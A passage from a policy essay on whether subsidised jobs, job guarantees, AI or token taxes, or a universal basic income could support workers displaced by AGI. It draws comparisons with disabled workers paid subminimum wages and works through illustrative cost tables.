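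The New York workshop, on the other hand, could not have kept most of its workers without grants and donations. Nobody knows how many certificate workers were in each situation, because no study has placed each of them in the job that suited them best. Many of the workers Colorado and Oregon could trace found ordinary jobs, but some had publicly funded job coaches, another cost that the workers' output does not cover.

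With AGI, workers could have low output and also be underpaid. The cost of using AGI instead would lower the maximum an employer would pay for a person's work, and the employer could pay even less if its workers had few other offers.

### Income without a job

People can live without a wage if they own enough capital or if someone gives them an income. At a 5 percent return, an income of $40,000 a year requires $800,000 of capital, which few people have. Without wages, most people would depend on public payments, as most certificate workers already do for much of their income.

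Some disabled people regard life without a job as a good life. The painter and writer Sunaura Taylor, quoted in *Disability Antiwork Politics* (Shotwell, 2025), wrote in 2004 that she lived on disability benefits, spent most of her time painting, and was "very happy not working". *AI, Disability, and the Coming Demand for Universal Basic Income* (2026), a post on a disability studies blog, describes disabled people as "early inhabitants" of a future without work.

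People who live on social assistance or disability support have mostly been poor. Shotwell reports that a single person on ordinary social assistance in Ontario receives at most C$733 a month, and one on disability support receives C$1,169. A studio flat in Ottawa routinely costs more than C$1,000. Governments have kept these payments low even though most people work and only a minority claim them.

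The conclusion therefore holds only for people who are meant to keep jobs. If a government gave everyone a good income, nobody would need a subsidised job to survive. The case for subsidised jobs would then rest on the other things work provides, such as the sense of value that the refugees in Bangladesh got from paid work but not from cash.

### A majority of voters

Even near the programme's height, certificate workers were too few to decide a national election on their own, and Congress could leave the rules on their pay unchanged for decades. If most adults could no longer earn a living, politicians would have to listen to them. A commenter on charlesd353's essay expects conservatives to stop insisting that people work for their income once nobody can.

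That majority might take a long time to form. If AI displaced a tenth of workers first, the nine-tenths still employed might treat them with the suspicion that disabled claimants already face. *AI, Disability, and the Coming Demand for Universal Basic Income* describes how stories of railway workers who faked disabilities fed the belief that disability benefits are a loophole. The post predicts that lawyers and analysts who lose their jobs will envy people on those benefits and demand the same security.

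The comparison already holds in one respect, since some displaced workers claim disability benefits, and some of those displaced by AGI probably would too. Vu and Yin cite research showing that applications rise when jobs disappear, and that middle-aged people displaced by robots increasingly enrol in disability insurance. These workers' health may not have changed much, but employers would no longer hire them with the health they had. Officials have long used disability to decide who must work and who may receive support without working, and the disability theorist Marta Russell, whom Shotwell also quotes, considered this role central to the category.

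### A standard that keeps moving

A disabled worker on a certificate is measured against a standard that changes slowly. An experienced cleaner takes about as long to clean a mirror this year as last year, so a worker who improves from 50 to 80 percent of that pace will probably stay at 80 percent. Coaching, better tools and a better-matched job are worth paying for because the gain lasts.

A machine can improve faster than any person. Suppose training doubles a worker's output over ten years, while the cost of having a machine do the same task halves every year. By the end, the worker's daily output is worth about a five-hundredth of what it was, even though the training succeeded by any ordinary measure.

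Experienced people are also scarce, so the accounting firm gained by hiring a slower person to scan documents. A firm that can rent as many machines as it needs has no such reason to share out the work. The comparison is too optimistic here because many of the methods that worked for disabled people relied on a standard set by human workers, which was fixed and limited.

### Who would pay the tax

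Taxes on other workers' wages have paid for much of the support that disabled workers receive. This works while few people need support. Suppose each person who needs it gets half the average wage. If 1 percent of adults need support, a tax of about 0.5 percent on everyone else's wages covers the cost. If half of adults need it, the tax is 50 percent. If 90 percent need it, the remaining workers would have to pay four and a half times what they earn.

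Governments would instead have to tax or own capital. In the most hopeful case, there would be plenty to tax. The commenter on charlesd353's essay gives the example of a 10 percent tax on an economy 100 times the size of today's, which would raise ten times today's entire output. That revenue would let governments support everyone far more generously than any government now supports disabled people.

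But the owners of AI may live in another country. charlesd353 warns that some countries might take a much larger share of the gains, or help only their own citizens. If a country loses its jobs to foreign AI companies, most of its voters could favour generous support, but it could have very little to tax to fund it.

### Worth and output

Even if the economics were sound, disabled people would have reason to object to the comparison. It uses them as a measure of how far everyone else might fall. It also equates disability with low output, although the deaf couriers made more money for their employer than their colleagues did. And it seems to accept that people are worth what they produce. OnlySky's *Disabled people live in the future*, an essay on what others could learn from disabled people's lives, questions that assumption.

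A wage is a price that depends on who else can do a job and how cheaply, and charlesd353's essay makes no claim about what anyone is worth as a person. But this is not enough to defend the comparison, because institutions do not separate a person's wage from their worth. A wage affects a person's housing and how others treat them, and a subminimum wage certificate describes a worker as a percentage of somebody else.

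A better reply is that the comparison shows output to be a bad measure of anyone's worth. Suppose a hospital installs a machine that operates better than its surgeon at almost no cost. The surgeon's skill and character are the same as before. If the surgeon is also worth no less as a person, then that worth never depended on output, and low productivity ratings never justified treating people as worth less.

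Disability theorists reached this conclusion long before AGI was a practical concern. Russell argued that a society that treats work as the main test of human worth will marginalize people who cannot work. Paul Abberley, another theorist whom Shotwell discusses, noticed that technology can bring a disabled person into work only if the person and the technology together produce something that others value. The clerks who slowed down their AI would not meet that condition, whether or not they were disabled.

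One risk of this reply is that an employer or government could use the argument that nobody needs to work as an excuse not to help disabled people who want to. Only 17 percent of American adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities who receive state services have a paid job in the community, and 45 percent of those without one say they want one, according to figures that Curry and colleagues cite. It is also galling for disabled people to be told that support will become respectable once professionals such as lawyers need it.

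Paying everyone the same universal income would not treat everyone equally, because someone who needs daily care or an adapted home has higher costs. *AI, Disability, and the Coming Demand for Universal Basic Income* welcomes a universal income because it would put disabled people on the same footing as everyone else and remove the stigma of claiming. But Ontario's disability support currently pays about C$5,200 a year more than ordinary assistance. If a single flat payment replaced both, disabled people would lose that difference unless the government kept a supplement, which would still require it to decide who counts as disabled.

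## Which arrangements could keep people in work alongside AGI

Suppose a machine can do an hour of a person's work for $20, and its price then falls to $5 and later to 50 cents, while people still need $20 an hour to live. As in the packing example, employing a person costs $3 an hour on top of wages, so the wage ceiling is $3 below the machine's price. Paying $20 anyway leaves a shortfall equal to the difference.

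| Machine's price for an hour of human work | Wage ceiling | Shortfall per hour at a $20 wage | Shortfall per year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $17 | $3 | $6,000 |
| $5 | $2 | $18 | $36,000 |
| $0.50 | −$2.50 | $22.50 | $45,000 |

The fixed $20 is a pessimistic assumption, because living costs might fall too. If people needed only $10 an hour, the last shortfall would be $12.50.

### Lower pay or a better-matched job

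If pay matches output, the worker bears the whole shortfall. Subminimum wage certificates compare workers with other people, so a government would need a new law to let employers base anyone's pay on what a machine would cost. At $17 an hour, a worker would need about 47 hours a week to earn as much as 40 hours at $20. At $2 an hour, it would take 400 hours, more than the 168 in a week. Once the machine costs 50 cents, the employer loses money even if the person works for nothing. Low pay would keep some jobs legal and profitable for a while, but workers would have to get most of their income elsewhere, as many certificate workers do from benefits.

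Supported employment leaves the wage at $20 and tries to raise the person's output. To be worth hiring, the person has to produce $23 worth of work an hour. When the machine costs $20, the person has to produce 15 percent more than before, which a good coach or a better-matched job might achieve. If the machine costs $5, the person would have to produce 4.6 times as much, and if it costs 50 cents, 46 times.

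An employment specialist could instead look for customers who want a human. At the lowest machine price, customers would have to pay at least $22.50 an hour more for a person than for a machine. Some might pay that for a carer or a musician, but few would pay it to have their documents scanned.

Governments could also share out the remaining paid work. The economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner consider earlier retirement and shorter working weeks in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). If 100 people cut their week from 40 hours to 32, they free enough work for 25 more people, though everyone earns a fifth less unless someone makes up the difference. The economists point out that sharing work helps only if displaced workers can do the jobs that others give up. It also doesn't make the work more valuable, so it stops helping once a person's work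 is worth less than their wage.

### Contracts, quotas and protected jobs

Under a reserved contract, the buyer pays $23 for an hour of human work whatever the machine costs. At first this is 15 percent more than the machine would cost, the highest premium New York allows its preferred suppliers. When the machine costs 50 cents, the buyer pays 46 times as much as it needs to, so the jobs last only as long as the buyer is required to pay for them.

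A cheaper machine also makes cheating more profitable. A contractor that charged for human work but secretly used a machine would gain $3 an hour at the first machine price and $22.50 at the last. AbilityOne took five years to act on complaints that one contractor was faking its disabled workforce, even though cheating was far less profitable then.

A quota's levy would have to be larger than the annual shortfall per place, which is $6,000 at the first price, $36,000 at the second and $45,000 at the third. Germany's highest rate, just under €10,000 a year, would be enough only at the first price.

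A higher levy would create a different problem, because the cheapest way to fill the quota would be to put people on the payroll and give them nothing to do. When a machine costs 50 cents, a firm loses $22.50 for each hour an employee works but only $20 if it pays the employee to stay at home. The quota would then provide an income at the employer's expense, but not the work it was supposed to protect.

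A law that reserved a kind of job for humans, such as driving taxis, would pass the same costs on to customers. They would pay $23 for something a machine could do for 50 cents, so poorer customers might have to go without.

### Subsidies that grow into the whole wage

A wage subsidy would have to cover 15 percent of the wage at the first price, 90 percent at the second and 112.5 percent at the third. At the third price, the state pays the whole wage and gives the employer another $2.50 for having the worker there, so the worker in effect receives an income on condition of turning up.

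The state could instead pay the person $20 an hour for not working. The difference in cost is simple:

cost of a subsidised job − cost of an equal income = extra cost of using a person − machine's price

Compared with an equal cash payment, the subsidised job saves the state $17 an hour with the machine at $20 and $2 with it at $5. With the machine at 50 cents, the job costs $2.50 more than the cash. The job costs the state less only while the person's net output is above zero. Below that, the state might still choose the job, as Korinek and Juelfs' formula for work subsidies allows, if it did enough good for the worker or other people to make up for both the extra cost and the worker's lost free time.

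Officials would have to keep adjusting the subsidy. If they set it at $3 and the machine's price fell from $20 to $19, the employer would start losing money. An employer would also have a reason to understate the machine's price, just as it gains from underrating a worker's productivity.

Smaller measures would fail sooner. Dynan and colleagues calculate that abolishing payroll taxes would make workers about 15 percent cheaper to employ. On a $20 job that is about $3, enough to close the gap at the first price but only a sixth of it at the second. They also discuss wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. A lapsed American programme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $20 an hour to $17 would have received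 $1.50 an hour. Someone whose pay fell to $2, if that were legal, would have received $9, leaving them $9 below their old wage.

### The cost for tens of millions of workers

The table multiplies the annual shortfalls by the number of subsidised workers. American GDP is roughly $32 trillion a year. The final column uses the most disruptive of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, in which AI makes GDP 35 percent higher after 30 years than it would otherwise have been. Raising today's GDP by 35 percent would give $43.2 trillion.

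| Subsidised workers | Machine at $20 | Machine at $5 | Machine at $0.50 | Last cost as share of current GDP | Last cost as share of larger GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $60bn | $360bn | $450bn | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 50 million | $300bn | $1.8tn | $2.25tn | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| 100 million | $600bn | $3.6tn | $4.5tn | 14.1% | 10.4% |

Ten million is about 6 percent of the American labour force, close to the job loss in that scenario. Employing so many people has a precedent in the 1930s, when the Works Progress Administration and the Civilian Conservation Corps each employed about 3 million people and the labour force was about 50 million.

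If AI could replace a hundred million workers, more than half the workforce, it would probably raise output by much more than 35 percent. If GDP doubled, subsidizing those workers would cost 7 percent of it. A rich enough country could afford the jobs, but its government would still have to collect the money.

Under present tax rules, the extra income might not raise enough revenue to fund these jobs. In the same scenario, all of that income goes to owners of capital, and Dynan and colleagues estimate that the federal government would tax it at about 15 percent. That would raise about $1.7 trillion on an extra $11.2 trillion, but funding 50 million workers at the lowest machine price would cost $2.25 trillion. Covering that cost entirely from the extra income would require taxing it at 20 percent, and funding 100 million workers would require 40 percent.

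### Taxing something other than wages

About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. Their technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), works out the most a government could raise from wages as their share of the economy shrinks:

maximum revenue as a share of output = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

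Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and labour receives half of all income, a tax on wages can raise at most 40 percent of output. If labour receives a tenth, the maximum is 9.5 percent, and raising that much would require taxing wages at about 95 percent. American governments now collect about 25 percent of GDP in total.

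Taxing subsidised wages would not solve the problem, because the state would mostly be recovering its own money.

Korinek and Lockwood would first shift taxes toward consumption. A consumption tax collects money from people who live on profits as well as those who live on wages, and it does not discourage companies from investing. They think a tax on AI tokens, the small units of text or data by which companies measure AI use, makes sense when consumers pay it. A tax on businesses' tokens, compute or robots would discourage the investment that makes the economy richer. They would tax AI capital directly only later, when AI systems use much of what they produce and little of it reaches human consumers. In their simple model of that stage, the best annual tax on AI capital is about 4 percent of its value. Korinek is an unpaid member of the economic advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company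 that such taxes would affect.

Others want to tax capital sooner. Ramzanali, a policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) that the leading AI developers are not yet profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A government that waits for them to report profits may collect little while jobs are already disappearing. Five large companies that sell AI infrastructure and products received about $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Dynan and colleagues think higher taxes on capital would raise substantial sums if capital income surged, but would also reduce investment, especially if companies could move abroad.

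*Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, also opposes taxes on AI use, tokens and compute. It argues that AI is unlikely to destroy the tax revenue from wages quickly, and that making productive technology more expensive would hurt national competitiveness. If it is right about the timing, governments have longer to change their tax systems, but under the formula above, they can still raise only a limited amount from wages once labour's share has fallen.

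### A tax on tokens to pay for jobs

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in August 2026, is the proposal that most directly links AI taxes to human jobs. According to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), AI companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell or their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. The rate would rise with unemployment. The money would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, nonprofits and unions to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care. PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, adds that the jobs would offer at least 30 hours a week, health insurance and paid leave.

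The tax is also supposed to save existing jobs by making automation more expensive. In the thought experiment, a 15 percent tax raises the price of a $20 machine to $23, so a person paid $20 an hour can compete. Reaching $23 would take a 360 percent tax on a $5 machine and a 4,500 percent tax on a 50-cent machine. At low machine prices, the tax can therefore do little except raise money.

The tax would also raise less money on each task as AI became cheaper. Suppose the rate is 20 percent. If an hour of machine work costs $5, the tax raises $1 and reduces the shortfall for an hour of human work to $17, so it takes 17 hours of machine work to pay for one subsidised hour of human work. If an hour of machine work costs 50 cents, the tax raises 10 cents, and it takes 224 hours. The programme could grow only if people used vastly more AI as its price fell, or if Congress kept raising the rate.

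In an exchange reproduced by TaxProf Blog, an interviewer told Casar that economists think higher corporate taxes would be more efficient. He answered that AI use would rise along with unemployment, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution prefer broader reform of taxes on capital, and warn that a specific AI tax would slow adoption and do much less than its supporters hope. Casar is right that the money should grow with the need, but a broad tax on capital or consumption could also do that if AI made the economy richer, without depending on the price of tokens.

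Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon has proposed ending federal tax breaks for data centres and taxing their operators' receipts. He wants much of the money to help people whom AI harms, but his August paper left the exact uses open. In a Cato Institute post, *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, Michel (2026) warns that high effective rates could stop companies from building the data centres. Economists at the Tax Foundation, whom Leddy also quotes, fear that ending the tax breaks would push data centres overseas. If they are right, a country that relied on this tax to fund millions of jobs would risk losing that funding.

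### A right to a job

Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts wants to guarantee a public job to every adult who seeks one. Her resolution, described in *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026), calls for an enforceable legal right to a job, with programs funded federally and run locally. The jobs would include caring for children and older people, building transport systems and protecting the environment. They would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). At a machine price of 50 cents, that wage leaves a shortfall of $27.50 an hour, or $55,000 a year. For 10 million people, the shortfall would be $550 billion a year, not counting the health care and other benefits that Pressley also wants.

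Pressley names disabled people among those the guarantee should help. An enforceable right would address a weakness of Samhall, which has a financial incentive to recruit the most productive people. A local programme could not turn someone away because a more productive applicant was available. But it would still have to design a job that the person could do, and enforcing the right in court would not produce more skilled supervisors. The guarantee would not help people who cannot do any of the jobs on offer, so they would still need an income.

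Dynan and colleagues argue that public jobs on this scale should need little training or equipment, give workers a sense of purpose and avoid displacing private employers. Construction, the mainstay of 1930s programmes, now depends on skilled labour and machinery. They think personal care fits better, because an ageing population will need more of it and many people will be unable to afford it. They expect machines to take over some care but demand for human carers to stay high.

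The elderly woman would pay $15 an hour more for a human visitor than for a machine. If the machine costs 50 cents an hour, she would pay up to $15.50 for a visitor who earns $20 and costs $23 in total. That leaves a shortfall of $7.50 an hour, compared with $22.50 if she had no preference for a human. If she has no money, the state has to pay the full $23, but $15.50 of that buys something she wants. A job guarantee that mostly provided such visits would waste much less than one that kept people packing boxes.

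Not everyone can be a carer or wants to be, and a reluctant carer could do harm. A programme for tens of millions of people would also need other jobs that involve dealing with people, or would have to accept that some of its work had little value to anyone but the worker.

### Training, retention and slower automation

Other proposals try to keep people in ordinary jobs. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would make the AI industry pay for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net, according to supporters quoted in Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Dynan and colleagues find that American job training has a mixed record, though programmes that prepare people for specific industries with strong local demand have produced lasting gains in earnings. If machines can do every job cheaply, such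 training will help only if customers will pay for a human with the new skill.

Anthropic (2026) outlines policies that become more interventionist as unemployment rises. At about 5 percent unemployment, it suggests tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles when they adopt AI, though it acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud. At about 10 percent, it would support rules that slow displacement, as long as they applied to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, it would expand public spending on human-facing work and consider a universal basic income, along with new taxes on AI and capital to pay for such support.

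The framework warns that some of its early measures could do harm if demand for human labour never recovered, because they would tie income more closely to having a job. This fits the falling-price test. A retention credit makes sense when the shortfall is $3 and may shrink again as workers learn new roles. When the shortfall is $22.50 and permanent, the credit mainly determines who receives public money, and it favours people who happened to have a job when the programme began.

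### Income without a work requirement

Some proposals would pay people directly. OpenAI has suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to every citizen. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's paper does not say how to finance the fund. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would create a sovereign wealth fund for AI and distribute the money to Americans or in other ways Congress chose. One critic, Thomson Reuters reports, objects that funds in Norway and Alaska began with income from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas the AI companies are private. That makes the Sanders fund harder to start, but once a fund owns shares, its income rises with profits and does not depend on anyone having a job.

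In the short term, Congress could also extend unemployment benefits. A bill that Wyden introduced in October would pay them for up to 52 weeks, instead of the usual maximum of 26, when unemployment reached 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). That could help someone who needs time to find another job, but not someone whose work will never again be worth a living wage.

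A universal basic income would last longer and cost much more. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion. Paying everyone $40,000, the annual wage in the thought experiment, would cost about $13 trillion, or more than 40 percent of current GDP. People with high incomes would return much of that in tax, so the net cost would be lower.

Paying $40,000 each to only the 100 million people who would otherwise need subsidised jobs would cost $4 trillion. Employing them when a machine costs 50 cents would cost $4.5 trillion. The effect on a government's budget therefore depends far more on whether it pays everyone or only those without a living wage than on whether it provides jobs or cash.

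Research that Dynan and colleagues cite found that, compared with existing benefits, a basic income would direct a much larger share of public money to childless people who are neither elderly nor disabled. Existing recipients would lose out unless the government spent much more in total. But a work requirement also has a drawback for disabled people, because officials would have to decide who was unable to work and exempt them.

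Americans seem to prefer jobs to cash as a response to AI unemployment. *AI could destroy the labor market* (Bruenig, 2026) describes a poll in which 54 percent wanted the government to create good jobs and 17 percent preferred direct income support. The gap was much smaller in a survey of 12,000 Americans, cited by Dynan and colleagues, that asked people to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. In that survey, 39 percent chose a guaranteed jobs programme and 31 percent a universal payment. The questions differed in other ways too, but people may become more willing to accept cash once they imagine that most work has gone.

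In an essay for Democracy Journal, the economist Gene Sperling proposes spending AI revenue on jobs that give purpose to workers and to the people they help, along with a basic floor for anyone who works or contributes economically. He opposes equal payments to everyone, arguing that they would use up the money regardless of need. But a floor that depends on contributing could exclude people who cannot contribute in a way officials recognise.

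A government could also combine the two by paying everyone without a living wage the equivalent of $15 an hour and offering an optional job that pays an extra $5 an hour. At a machine price of 50 cents, each person who took the job would still cost the state $22.50 an hour, the same as under a full wage subsidy. But someone who left a bad job would lose $5 an hour instead of $20, so the employer would have to offer work that people want to do. One of Anthropic's proposals is similar. It would make monthly payments to displaced workers who have run out of unemployment benefits, and higher payments to those who take jobs in fields such as care and education.

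German workshops already combine benefits with a small wage, but their workers' representatives want a living wage instead. People may value a $5 wage with a $15 top-up much less than a $20 wage if they regard the top-up as charity, and the experiments with the Rohingya refugees suggest that how a family regards the money can matter. If everyone received the $15 as a right, or as a return on shares they owned, it might not carry the same stigma.
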